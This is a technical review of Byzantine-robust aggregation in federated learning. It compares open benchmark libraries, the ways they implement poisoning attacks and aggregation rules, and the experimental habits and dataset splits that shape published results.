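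The outcome still depends on the range of strengths τ the experimenter allows. Against the plain mean, the distance keeps growing with τ, so the search returns the largest value allowed. The distance stops growing against the trimmed mean once the malicious values fall below the lowest honest ones.

A more basic limitation is that distance does not measure direction. Suppose the honest mean is (1, 0). One attack moves the aggregate to (1, 1.2), a distance of 1.2, and another moves it to (−0.1, 0), a distance of 1.1. The search selects the first, which keeps all of the progress along the honest direction and adds a sideways error, even though the second would make the model worse with every small step.

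Opt-ALIE is especially open to this problem. Because standard deviations are never negative, ALIE shifts every coordinate the same way, whatever the sign of the honest mean there. It therefore opposes training in some coordinates and pushes the model further in its current direction in others. Fang and colleagues tested their own attack with two objectives, maximising plain deviation and maximising deviation against the direction of training. Plain deviation worked as well as the directed version against Krum, but the directed version was substantially stronger against the trimmed mean and the median. González and colleagues show a run in which the trimmed mean, applied after clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, performs well under Opt-ALIE but worse under two other attacks. Opt-ALIE's failure to oppose training in every coordinate may be part of the reason, though their plot cannot isolate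 this effect.

The search also treats every round separately, although Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the success of ALIE and IPM to a small bias that stays consistent from round to round and accumulates. Choosing the largest deviation in each round may not make the final model as inaccurate as possible. Finding the sequence of deviations that does would require simulating the rest of training for every candidate.

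## Which open libraries run these tests?

Six open libraries contain both robust aggregation rules and attacks, so experimenters no longer have to program them. Each library has its own selection of rules and attacks and its own way of describing an experiment. Some libraries also use the same name for different computations, which limits how far their results can be compared.

### The six libraries

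Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues released AggregaThor, the oldest of these libraries, in 2019 for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. It supports only FedSGD, and Li and colleagues criticise it for offering little room to customise attacks and defences. *Garfield*, by Guirguis, Plassmann and colleagues, later provided versions for both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the framework that all the newer libraries use.

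FedSecurity, originally called FedMLSecurity, is a component of FedML, a general library for federated learning. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 defences and nine attacks. Three of the attacks try to reconstruct clients' private data, so they do not test aggregation rules. The main untargeted attack has three modes. In random mode, the client sends arbitrary parameters. In zero mode, it sends a model full of zeros, which amounts to an update of −w. In flipping mode, it sends 2w − w_k, which is sign flipping with λ = 1. The list does not include IPM, Min-Max, the Fang attack or mimic. It includes ALIE, but a copy of the readme on GitFront puts it under backdoor attacks, which teach a model to misclassify only chosen inputs.

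A FedSecurity user names an attack and a defence in separate short blocks of a settings file. The library's main advantage is the range of models it can train. Han and colleagues used it on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, with a dataset of biomedical questions. They ran another experiment on 70 edge devices instead of simulated clients.

Blades runs on Ray, a system that spreads a Python program over many processors. The readme by Li and colleagues lists nine rules and six attacks, of which only Min-Max adapts its strength. The readme's source also has an entry for the Fang attack, but the developers have disabled that entry. The user describes an experiment in a YAML file, a plain-text list of settings, and can give several values for any setting. Blades then runs every combination. The example in the paper sets the number of attackers to 0 or 5, the rule to mean or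 median, and the attack to label flipping, weak IPM or strong IPM, which makes 12 runs. Six of these runs have no attackers, so the attack setting has no effect on them.

Blades can run several simulated clients on one processor, so it can handle large federations on ordinary hardware. In Li and colleagues' timing test, a round took 4.5 seconds with 64 clients and 34.5 seconds with 512. At those speeds, the 2,000 rounds they use for FedSGD would take two and a half hours with 64 clients and 19 hours with 512.

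FLPoison, the library behind Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, has the largest set of attacks. Its 15 attacks are eight untargeted attacks on the updates (including Fang, Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic), label flipping and six backdoor attacks. Of its 17 defences, 11 are meant to counter attacks on the updates and six to counter poisoned data. Bucketing is the only pre-aggregation step among them. The library supports FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt, but Zhang and colleagues set FedOpt's server learning rate to 1, which makes it identical to their FedAvg under plain averaging with equal client weights.

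ByzFL has the widest choice of pre-aggregation methods: NNM, bucketing, fixed clipping and ARC. González and colleagues list ten aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum, the geometric median and centered clipping, but not DnC, SignGuard (which filters updates by the signs of their coordinates) or FLTrust. The attacks they list include the searched versions of ALIE and IPM, but not Min-Max or Fang. So to test NNM against Min-Max, for example, a user must add one of them to a library that has the other. Users can call any ByzFL rule or attack without training a model.

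ByzPy is mainly a system for running computations, which it can spread over threads, processes, graphics cards or networked machines. It provides aggregation rules such as Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, along with simulated attackers. It also has examples of peer-to-peer training, which needs no server. Its release page describes no data splitter, experiment file or score, so users have to supply these parts of a benchmark themselves.

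Two other libraries run related tests. BackFed benchmarks backdoor attacks and the defences against them. SafeFL tests robust aggregation under secure multi-party computation, in which servers combine updates that none of them can read.

| Library | Year | Framework | Training | Rules and defences | Attacks | Data splits | Tuning support | Release or latest activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
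| AggregaThor | 2019 | TensorFlow | FedSGD | Includes Multi-Krum and Bulyan | Little customisation | IID | None | Research code from 2019 |
| FedSecurity | 2023 | PyTorch | FedSGD, FedAvg, FedOpt and others | 16 | 9 | IID, non-IID | None | Module of FedML |
| Blades | 2022–2024 | PyTorch, Ray | FedSGD, FedAvg | 9 | 6 | IID, Dirichlet, sharding | Grid search | Last change February 2025 |
| FLPoison | 2025 | PyTorch | FedSGD, FedAvg, FedOpt | 17 | 15 | IID, Dirichlet | Settings file per experiment | Code released with the paper |
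| ByzFL | 2025 | PyTorch, NumPy | FedSGD, FedAvg | At least 10, plus 4 pre-aggregation steps | At least 7 | IID, Dirichlet, similarity | Lists of values in one file | Version 0.0.11 |
| ByzPy | By May 2026 | PyTorch | User's own | Includes Krum, trimmed mean, geometric median | Several | User's own | None | Version 0.1.4 |

FedSecurity, Blades, FLPoison and ByzFL share five aggregation rules: Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping. Blades, FLPoison and ByzFL also share four attacks: label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE and IPM.

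### A benchmark run in ByzFL

The sample configuration file specifies 144 training runs. It is written in JSON, another plain-text format for settings. The version printed in González and colleagues' paper contains comment lines, which standard JSON does not allow, so a user who copies it has to delete them first. A short script then calls the function run_benchmark with the number of runs to carry out in parallel.

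For each run, the software divides the training images among the ten honest clients. Each round uses a sample of the clients. The honest clients in the sample train on their own data, and the attack function computes the malicious vectors from the honest clients' updates. The server clips all the updates, applies the median or the trimmed mean, and changes the model. The software measures test accuracy at regular intervals and saves the results to a folder.

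The file sets f only once and gives the trimmed mean no parameters of its own, so the rule evidently receives the true number of attackers. A user can test a wrong guess of that number by writing a short script that passes separate values of f to the rule, NNM and the attack.

Finally, a plotting function turns the folder into heatmaps, one for each rule. In the sample, each heatmap has 12 cells, one for each pairing of f with a data division, and each cell summarises six runs. A cell's colour shows the highest accuracy reached during training, under the attack for which that figure was lowest.

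EPFL and INRIA's *ByzFL Documentation* shows the output of one small run, with three honest clients and one attacker on non-IID MNIST. The attacker uses IPM with a strength of 3, which would reduce the plain mean of the four updates to zero. With clipping, NNM and the trimmed mean, the model still learned, but unevenly, with accuracy of 93.2% after 300 steps, 85.9% after 400 and 95.4% after 500. Accuracy peaked at 97.8%, the figure a heatmap would record, and ended at 97.3%.

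### The developers' criticisms of each other

Blades is designed to be extended, although González and colleagues write that it reproduces the experiments of its own paper but "is not designed to be extended or built upon". Li and colleagues name extensibility as one of their three goals, and their code lets users insert a new attack at fixed points during training. Their label-flipping example is a single short function. Users can also add a defence by writing a variant of the server class. fedlib, a general federated-learning library, builds on Blades, and its readme repeats Blades' instructions and still calls the software Blades in them.

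The criticism is fairer when applied to how Blades is maintained. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, the code last changed in February 2025 and the last packaged release was in November 2023. Shenghui Li made nearly all of the project's 54 recorded commits, and there were none in the year before May 2026. ByzFL's future is also uncertain. EPFL's Center for Digital Trust lists the library, by González and colleagues, in its showcase, but marks its own support as inactive and the laboratory's as unknown.

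González and colleagues also claim that general frameworks, including FedML and Flower, do not natively support Byzantine attacks. This was out of date for FedML by 2025, since FedSecurity had been part of it for two years. The claim is partly true for Flower. One Flower example project compares averaging, the trimmed mean and Krum under sign flipping, and another Flower project has code that runs Gaussian, ALIE, Fang and Min-Max attacks. But these projects are separate, so a user still has to assemble a systematic comparison.

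Li and colleagues' table marks FedMLSecurity as lacking FedSGD, but Han and colleagues list FedSGD among the methods compatible with FedMLSecurity. Han and colleagues correctly fault Blades for having no data-reconstruction attacks, but this matters only to users who want to study privacy.

Zhang and colleagues describe FLPoison as, to the best of their knowledge, the first large-scale unified benchmark for poisoning defences in federated learning. Their paper cites neither Blades, whose evaluation already included about 1,500 trials, nor FedSecurity, which covered both Byzantine and backdoor attacks. FLPoison does test more attacks and defences together than either, with 2,040 settings.

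### Do implementations of the same rule agree?

Multi-Krum users must choose m, the number of updates to average. Theoretical work often uses m = n − f, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers, or 9 for ten clients and one attacker. Han and colleagues used m = 5 and kept it at 5 when they raised the number of clients to 100, 10% of them malicious, so their version discarded 95 of the 100 updates. A mean of 5 independent updates has 18 times the variance of a mean of 90, the number n − f would give, although the gap should be smaller in practice because Multi-Krum selects central updates.

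Han and colleagues also state that the number of attackers, f, must satisfy f < (n − m)/2 − 1. With ten clients and m = 5, this allows one attacker, yet they also tested two and three. If m = n − f, the condition cannot hold for any number of clients. A result for "Multi-Krum" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing m.

The computed geometric median depends on how many passes of the Weiszfeld algorithm the software makes. Zhang and colleagues leave this number as a parameter T, and the papers on Blades and ByzFL do not state it. The four-vector example from the first section shows how much the number of passes can change the result. In the table, the algorithm starts from the plain mean.

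| Passes | Attacker sends (−4, −5, −6) | Attacker sends (−400, −500, −600) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | (2, 2.5, 3) | (−97, −121.25, −145.5) |
| 3 | (1.73, 2.62, 3.51) | (−1.2, −1.4, −1.6) |
| 4 | (1.75, 2.64, 3.53) | (1.6, 2.2, 2.8) |
| Exact minimum | (4, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 6) |

Under the large attack, the algorithm needs four passes before it moves the model in the right direction. Under the small attack, the result barely changes from pass to pass, because the sum of distances is almost the same everywhere between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The algorithm needs more than 200 passes to come within a distance of 1 of the exact answer. The example is unusually unfavourable, because the attacker pulls on the exact minimum as strongly as possible without moving it. But Pillutla and colleagues designed their method for only a few passes, so a benchmark that runs the algorithm to convergence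 tests a different rule from theirs.

"Bucketing" means different things in FLPoison and ByzFL. FLPoison lists it as a separate defence and applies Krum to the buckets by default, whereas ByzFL users choose which rule to apply. Poor results for bucketing in FLPoison may therefore be due to Krum. FLPoison's version of Bulyan also differs from the original, since its first stage scores all updates once and keeps the best instead of running Krum repeatedly.

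A rule's result can also depend on whether the server applies it to the clients' updates or to their complete models. In FLPoison's version of FedAvg, clients send complete models, and FedSecurity's defences also take complete models as input. The choice makes no difference for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, because adding the same vector to every input adds that vector to the output. Rules that use lengths or angles measured from zero, such as norm clipping and FLTrust, give different results unless the software first subtracts the old model.

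### Do implementations of the same attack agree?

The libraries' versions of the attacks differ at least as much. For ALIE, FLPoison uses the formula of Baruch and colleagues with only honest clients in the fraction. Li and colleagues refer to the same method in their text, but the example code in their paper adds one standard deviation to the mean. With 60 clients, the number in most of their experiments, and 12 attackers, the formula gives a shift of only about 0.26 standard deviations. ByzFL's standard version of ALIE uses a fixed strength. Its sample file creates federations of 11 clients with one attacker and 12 clients with two, and in both cases the formula would give a shift of zero, meaning no attack at all.

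For IPM, Li and colleagues multiply the mean of the honest updates by −ε, while Zhang and colleagues' formula multiplies the sum. If the software follows that formula, the same ε produces a malicious update 16 times as large when there are 16 honest clients. The formula may be a misprint, since Zhang and colleagues write just before it that the attacker calculates the mean, but anyone comparing the two libraries at equal ε should check the code.

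In Blades, a sign-flipping attacker reverses the gradient at every step of local training, which increases the error. In FedSecurity's flipping mode, the attacker trains honestly and reverses the finished update. The two attacks produce the same update with one local step but different updates with many. Suppose the error is w²/2 and the client starts at w = 1, with the 20 local steps and learning rate of 0.1 that Li and colleagues use for FedAvg. An honest client ends at 0.12, so its reversed update is +0.88. A client that reverses every gradient ends at 6.73, an update of +5.73, which is 6.5 times as large.

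ByzFL makes such discrepancies easier to find because EPFL and INRIA designed its rules and attacks to work directly on arrays of numbers. A developer can pass the same few vectors to ByzFL and another library and compare the outputs in seconds, before starting training runs that take days.

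## How have published papers tested their rules?

Comparing the settings of published tests requires collecting them paper by paper. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) did this for 50 papers and looked for six weaknesses in their experimental setups. Four of the five researchers had begun this work in a 2023 workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*. That paper demonstrated some of the weaknesses on one defence, FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack.

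### The survey of 50 papers

Khan and colleagues describe their 50 papers only as "top-tier", cite many of them as preprints, and give no search terms or criteria for inclusion. The sample also includes work other than aggregation rules: defences against backdoors, FedRecover itself, and Ditto, which changes how the clients train. The percentages therefore give a rough picture of common practice in the field up to 2023, the year of the newest papers.

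| Habit | Share of papers | Khan and colleagues' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets, chiefly MNIST | About 30% | The easy task may explain the result, not the rule |
| IID client data | About 50% | Malicious updates are easier to spot when honest ones are alike |
| Training with FedSGD | About 40% | Slow training gives attackers more rounds |
| No cross-device test | 76% (24% include one) | Costs and the share of attackers change with scale |
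| Simple attacks, such as noise or flipped labels | About 40% | Stronger attacks have been available for years |
| No results per client | 96% (4% report them) | An average can hide clients for whom the model fails |

The MNIST figure is the least reliable. According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers use MNIST "solely", but the body gives 30% as MNIST's share of the papers. Neither matches the appendix, which lists the settings of all 50 papers. There, 35 papers (70%) used MNIST, and six (12%) used only MNIST.

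The other shares agree better with the appendix. Twenty papers used only FedSGD, which is exactly 40%. Twenty papers, many of them the same ones, used only IID data, and three more used it alongside another split, so "around 50%" is slightly high. Thirteen papers used only simple attacks and seven more used only simple attacks and backdoors, which together make 40%. The appendix lists only one paper, Ditto, as reporting results per client, although 4% would be two papers.

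Some entries in Khan and colleagues' appendix are wrong or doubtful. The appendix lists Gaussian noise as the attack in Yin and colleagues' trimmed-mean paper, but they corrupted the training labels instead. It lists the Bulyan paper as covering both cross-silo and cross-device settings, although no experiment in that paper's main text had more than 57 clients. Khan and colleagues criticise an "exclusive reliance" on image data, yet their appendix includes papers that used tweets, Shakespeare's plays and Reddit posts.

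They present all six habits as sources of false security, but if slow training gives attackers more time, testing with FedSGD should make a rule look weaker than it would with FedAvg. Researchers also have a good reason to use FedSGD, because many of the convergence theorems assume that clients send one vector after every gradient step.

### The original tests side by side

Complaints about small tests date back to the first robust aggregation rules. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, used MNIST and spambase, a collection of 4,601 e-mails. One reviewer, whose report NeurIPS published, called these "extremely small data sets" and noted that Krum did much worse than plain averaging when nobody attacked, and did better only once a third of the clients were Byzantine.

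The table compares that paper with seven later ones, two of them recent. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) introduced FedLAW, which learns a weight for each client during training. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rule called TQ. Bit flipping is an attack that imitates a hardware fault.

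| Rule | Federation | Data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (2017) | Cross-silo, about a third Byzantine | MNIST, spambase; IID | Gaussian noise, long reversed gradient |
| Median and trimmed mean (2018) | 40 clients, 2 Byzantine; 10 clients, 1 Byzantine | MNIST; IID | Flipped or random labels |
| Bulyan (2018) | 39 clients, 9 Byzantine | MNIST, CIFAR-10; IID | One, of its authors' own design |
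| Centered clipping (2020, published 2021) | Cross-silo | MNIST, CIFAR-10; unequal class shares | Bit flipping, label flipping, ALIE |
| Bucketing (2020, published 2022) | 25 clients, 5 Byzantine | MNIST; IID and non-IID | Bit flipping, label flipping, ALIE, IPM, mimic |
| NNM (2023), MNIST experiments | 17 clients, 4 to 8 Byzantine | MNIST; Dirichlet split | Five |
| FedLAW (2025) | 200 clients, 20 to 80 Byzantine | MNIST, CIFAR-10; clients grouped by label | Label flipping, inverse gradient, backdoor, a combined attack, ALIE |
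| TQ (2026) | 20 or 25 clients, 2 to 12 Byzantine | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10; partly sorted by label | Gaussian noise, label flipping, bit flipping, ALIE, IPM, mimic |

All eight papers used MNIST, but hardly any two used the same federation. The corruption fraction ranges from 5% in one trimmed-mean experiment to 48% in one test of TQ. Even attacks with the same name differ. Karimireddy and colleagues set the strength of IPM to 0.1 in the bucketing paper, while Wang and colleagues set it to 7 with six attackers among 20 clients.

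The training settings vary just as much. The next table gives them for the MNIST experiments of three of the papers.

| Setting | Bulyan | NNM | TQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One hidden layer of 100 units | Small convolutional network | Convolutional network |
| Learning rate | 1 or 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Batch size | 83 | 25 | 32 |
| Momentum | None mentioned in the main text | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Rounds | 500 | 800 | 1,500 |
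| Compared with | Krum, a geometric-median rule | Krum, median, trimmed mean and geometric median, alone and with bucketing | Krum, median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Huber, MCA |

The highest learning rate in these papers is 50 times the lowest, so their accuracies can't be compared, even when two papers test Krum on MNIST under the same attack.

The rules that papers compare against have changed more than the datasets they use. Yin and colleagues compared their two rules, the median and the trimmed mean, only with the plain mean, although Krum had appeared the year before. Their convolutional network reached 94.3% accuracy under the plain mean without an attack. With one attacker among ten clients, it reached 77.3% under the plain mean, 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean. They set the trimming fraction equal to the share of Byzantine clients. Parsa and colleagues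 compared FedLAW with ten robust alternatives, including three combinations with bucketing, but left out NNM.

### Have recent papers changed these habits?

The two recent papers both use non-IID data throughout, which avoids one of the surveyed habits. Both also test the ALIE attack, so neither relies only on simple attacks. Wang and colleagues go further than most by testing what happens when the server overestimates the number of attackers, letting different clients run different attacks at the same time, and reporting each rule's worst result.

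Other habits persist, though two papers can't show how common they are today. Both papers still use MNIST and CIFAR-10, and neither includes a dataset that is naturally divided by person, such as handwriting samples grouped by writer. Both test federations in which every client takes part. Their main results are averaged over the whole test set, not reported per client. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clients send one vector after every gradient step, as in FedSGD.

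Neither paper's main comparison includes an attack designed against the new rule, which is a notable gap for FedLAW. In each round, the server makes a trial update with the current weights and sends the resulting model to the clients. Each client returns a new gradient and its loss on that model. The server then raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average, lowers the weights of clients that report a high loss, and sets the smallest weights to zero. A Byzantine client can therefore gain weight by reporting a loss of zero. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for false losses, but none of the five attacks they list targets this step.

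### Why a new rule wins in its own paper

A new rule nearly always outperforms the rules it is compared with in the paper that introduces it. This can happen without dishonesty, and researchers often disclose the choices that help their rule.

Researchers choose which attacks to test their rules against. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against the single-coordinate attack they had designed it to stop. The experiment confirmed that Bulyan worked against that attack, but it didn't test attacks they had not thought of. A year later, the ALIE attack defeated Bulyan.

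The TQ paper is a good case to study because Wang and colleagues report every attack separately. Their rule resembles centered clipping, but where centered clipping caps the pull of a distant update, TQ ignores it:

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\|x_i-v\|\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

A very long malicious vector is therefore the easiest kind for TQ to handle. Wang and colleagues write that IPM at a strength of 0.1 produces no outlier and that the plain mean can handle it. They raise the strength to 3(n − f)/f, which makes the malicious vectors longer than the honest ones. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, presumably a misprint, which would make the attackers push in the honest direction.) With six attackers among 20 clients, this strength turns the plain mean into −1.4 times the honest mean. The test is legitimate, but it favors TQ.

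The table shows how much the results depend on which attacks are included. It uses reported MNIST accuracies for 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, with half of the data sorted by label. The middle column gives each rule's lowest accuracy over all six attacks, and the last column gives its lowest accuracy when IPM and bit flipping are left out. Huber is closely related to centered clipping, and MCA (maximum correntropy aggregation) gives distant updates less weight.

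| Rule | Lowest of six attacks | Lowest without IPM and bit flipping |
|---|---|---|
| TQ | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 92.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 91.3% |
| MCA | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Huber | 9.8% | 95.1% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 92.3% |

With all six attacks, TQ leads by almost seven points. Without IPM and bit flipping, it comes third, behind the two rules that had been close to random guessing. With seven attackers, leaving out the same two attacks makes the median and TQ about equal, with the median at 91.9% and TQ at 91.5%. TQ's resistance to these two attacks is a real advantage, because a server can't choose how it will be attacked. But a paper that tested only the other four could have ranked other rules above TQ.

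Researchers also choose which version of each competitor to test. Wang and colleagues ran the other rules with NNM and bucketing, but they plot results for these combinations only for IPM on MNIST. Their tables covering all six attacks list the competitors without any pre-aggregation, although NNM had nearly tripled the trimmed mean's worst-case accuracy in Allouah and colleagues' experiment. They did, however, use an improved version of Krum so that it would perform satisfactorily. Several entries in their worst-case columns are also too high, mostly for competitors. For example, they list the geometric median's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three attackers as 64.6%, but its accuracy under IPM was 56.8%. TQ still ranks first after these entries are corrected.

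The strongest competing rule in a comparison may be run outside the range it was designed for. Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW reached 70.5% on CIFAR-10 under label flipping with 40% malicious clients, 8.3 points more than Bulyan, the next best rule. But Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious clients it is set to tolerate. With 200 clients, f can be at most 49, and this test had 80 malicious clients. If f were 80, the original rule would have to average n − 4f = −120 values in each coordinate, so the comparison must have used a smaller f or a different definition of Bulyan.

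Tuning can also decide the outcome. When El Mhamdi and colleagues trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 1, their attack ruined the model under both Krum and the geometric-median rule but did not affect Bulyan. At a rate of 0.2, Krum and the geometric-median rule withstood the same attack, though the model learned more slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues report both results, but reporting only the first would have made the two older rules look useless. Wang and colleagues attribute MCA's poor results partly to its hyperparameter, which they took from the original paper and which they say needs to adapt during training.

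Copying published settings does not guarantee a fair comparison. When Khan and colleagues re-ran FedRecover on Fashion-MNIST, they could not reach the published accuracy with the original learning rate of 0.0003, so they used 0.003 instead.

Tuning every competing method properly takes many training runs. Parsa and colleagues compare 12 methods, including plain averaging, under five attacks, four corruption fractions and two levels of heterogeneity, on two datasets and with five repetitions, for a total of 4,800 training runs. Trying four learning rates for each method in every setting would raise that to 19,200. Researchers who propose a rule have usually run it many times during development and could fix its problems along the way, but they may try competing rules only once.

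Authors then choose which settings to emphasise. Parsa and colleagues highlight settings with a large share of malicious clients and highly unequal data, where FedLAW's advantage is greatest, and note that several methods remain competitive when attackers are few. They plot accuracy against training epochs, although FedLAW needs two exchanges with the clients per epoch and standard federated training needs one. They also compare the methods at equal numbers of exchanges and report that FedLAW is still ahead. Results are selected again after the experiments are finished, because a new rule that loses to the median is hard to publish.

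### The case for small tests

Small experiments need little hardware. Wang and colleagues ran their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments on one server with a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card made for video games. A research group without much computing power can repeat such experiments, and can run several attacks and repetitions where a larger model would allow only one or two.

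Familiar settings also make it easier to compare new results with old ones. Khan and colleagues themselves fixed the share of malicious clients at 20% in most of their experiments because earlier studies had done so. They also say they do not dismiss small-scale experiments, since cross-silo federations are widely used. A test with 20 clients may be about right for a group of hospitals, even if it is unrealistic for phones.

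A small test is also enough to refute a general claim. If a rule is supposed to withstand any attack by a minority of clients, one failure on MNIST disproves the claim. For example, an experiment with only 25 clients on MNIST was enough to show that the mimic attack succeeds against Krum. A rule's success on MNIST is much weaker evidence, because the task is so easy that a model can tolerate considerable errors in its updates.

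In the Bulyan experiment, Krum failed at one learning rate and survived at another, so the first result alone would have shown only that Krum fails at that learning rate. Experimenters should try seriously to find settings in which a rule works before concluding that it has failed.

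## How much do the dataset, the division of data and the model change the verdict?

A rule may withstand an attack on MNIST because of the task. Khan and colleagues checked this by running the trimmed mean under the Fang attack, which they call Stat-Opt, with 20% of the clients malicious. They used four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits already divided by writer). When the clients trained with FedAvg, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere the paper reports MNIST accuracy of 98% without the attack and 96% with it, a slightly larger fall but still much smaller than the one on CIFAR-10.

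The runs also used different models. The MNIST clients trained a small convolutional network, while the CIFAR-10 clients trained the deeper, 20-layer ResNet-20, so the larger model may have contributed to the damage. The MNIST model also loses much more accuracy when clients train with the slower FedSGD, so its resistance doesn't depend on the images alone.

FedRecover, the method that repairs a model after an attack, showed a similar pattern. The repaired model ended about 1 point below its original accuracy on MNIST, 2.5 points below on Fashion-MNIST, 11 on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

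### Why an easy task hides an attack

How much attackers can harm the trimmed mean depends on how much the honest clients disagree. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and send values just below the lowest honest one in some coordinate. The rule removes those 20 values and the 20 highest honest ones. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean of the remaining 60 lies about 0.42σ below the honest mean. On an easy task the honest clients mostly agree, so this error is small compared with the honest mean and the model still moves in the right direction. On a hard task the honest mean may be smaller than 0.42σ in many coordinates, and in those the attack reverses the direction of training.

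Errors also do less damage when the task is easy. Many different parameter settings classify handwritten digits correctly, and a model that learns quickly can undo a bad step in the next few rounds. In Khan and colleagues' FedAvg runs, the MNIST model reached 98% accuracy within 50 rounds, which left the attackers little time to build up damage. Baruch and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since shifting the parameters by one standard deviation did far more harm on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

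Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far from the prediction. They made the tasks slightly harder by adding noise to the images or the labels. FLDetector still caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a false alarm, but it caught none on FEMNIST. They attribute the failure to honest updates lying further apart on FEMNIST, which leaves room for malicious updates among them.

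Easy datasets can also make good and bad rules look alike. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) reports tests in which 40% of clients were malicious and flipped the signs of their updates. Without a defence, accuracy dropped to about 10% on every dataset. Most of the robust rules withstood the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only Krum and the paper's own new rule stayed accurate on the more complex tasks. Results for a new rule in its own paper call for the usual caution, but a test on MNIST alone would not have distinguished Krum from the rules that failed on the harder tasks.

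### Two ways to divide a dataset

Experimenters who want non-IID clients mostly use one of two artificial splits. Fang and colleagues' split works with groups of clients:

1. Divide the clients at random into as many groups as there are classes, C.
2. Send each training example of class i to group i with probability b, called the bias, and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − b)/(C − 1).
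3. Within the group, give the example to a client chosen at random.

With ten classes, b = 0.1 produces IID data, and a larger b makes the groups differ more. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and 100 clients form ten groups of ten. At b = 0.5, a client in the cat group holds on average 250 cats and about 28 images of each other class. The other nine clients in its group have the same averages because step 3 doesn't depend on an image's class, so the data within each group is IID.

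The Dirichlet split has no groups. In one common version, the experimenter divides each class's images among the clients in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. A small α gives most of the class to a few clients, and the draws for different classes are independent. In another version, the experimenter draws a mix of classes for each client and gives all clients the same number of images. Khan and colleagues' histograms fit the first version, because the number of images per client varies widely. With 100 clients and α = 0.1, that version gives a client 500 CIFAR-10 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 470, whereas nearly every client holds close to 500 under Fang's split.

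They consider the Dirichlet split more realistic because clients in real federations hold different amounts of data and often lack some classes, whereas under Fang's split every client had every class except at b = 0.9. When they plotted each client as a point based on its class counts, the points formed separate clusters under Fang's split once b exceeded 0.2, but not under the Dirichlet split. They compared the plots by eye, with FEMNIST as the example of naturally divided data, and the comparison covers only the classes and amounts of data. Neither split reproduces differences within a class, such as two people writing the same letter differently.

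### How the split changes the result

The choice of split had a large effect on the trimmed mean. The table shows its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients.

| Split | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Stat-Opt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, b = 0.1 (IID) | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Fang, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

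The attack did three times as much damage under the most unequal Dirichlet split as under the most unequal Fang split. The Dyn-Opt attack lowered accuracy further, from 59% to 51%. But the model was slightly more accurate under that Dirichlet split when there was no attack, so accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to how much a split helps attackers.

Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the Dirichlet split being more heterogeneous, which spreads out the honest updates and makes malicious ones easier to hide. But the class mixes alone cannot explain it, because Fang's split is the more unequal when measured by how much the share of a given class varies between clients. The standard deviation of that share is about 0.27 in Fang's split at b = 0.9 and about 0.21 in the Dirichlet split at α = 0.1.

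The groups are a better explanation. Suppose each client's value in one coordinate is the share of trousers among its images, and the honest mean is 0.1. Under Fang's split with b = 0.9, ten clients have the value 0.9 and the other 90 have 0.011. A trimmed mean that removes 20 values from each end discards all ten high values and returns 0.011. If 20 random clients turn malicious and send very low values, the result is still 0.011, because the honest values left after trimming are all the same. Under the Dirichlet split with α = 0.1, the values left after trimming differ, and the same attack lowers the result from about 0.015 to 0.006.

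Real updates contain noise and depend on more than one class, so this example exaggerates the contrast. Unequal amounts of data probably widen the spread further. When clients make a fixed number of passes through their data, as in FedAvg, those with more images take more steps and usually send longer updates.

The trouser example also shows that a rule can do harm without any attacker. The trimmed mean returned 0.011 instead of the honest mean of 0.1 because it discarded all ten specialists as outliers. A wider spread among honest updates generally helps attackers, because they can move further from the honest mean without standing out and because the rule loses more information when it discards honest clients. Rules with a fixed distance threshold also discard more clients as the spread grows. The trimmed mean always removes the same number of values, but the resulting error grows with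 the spread.

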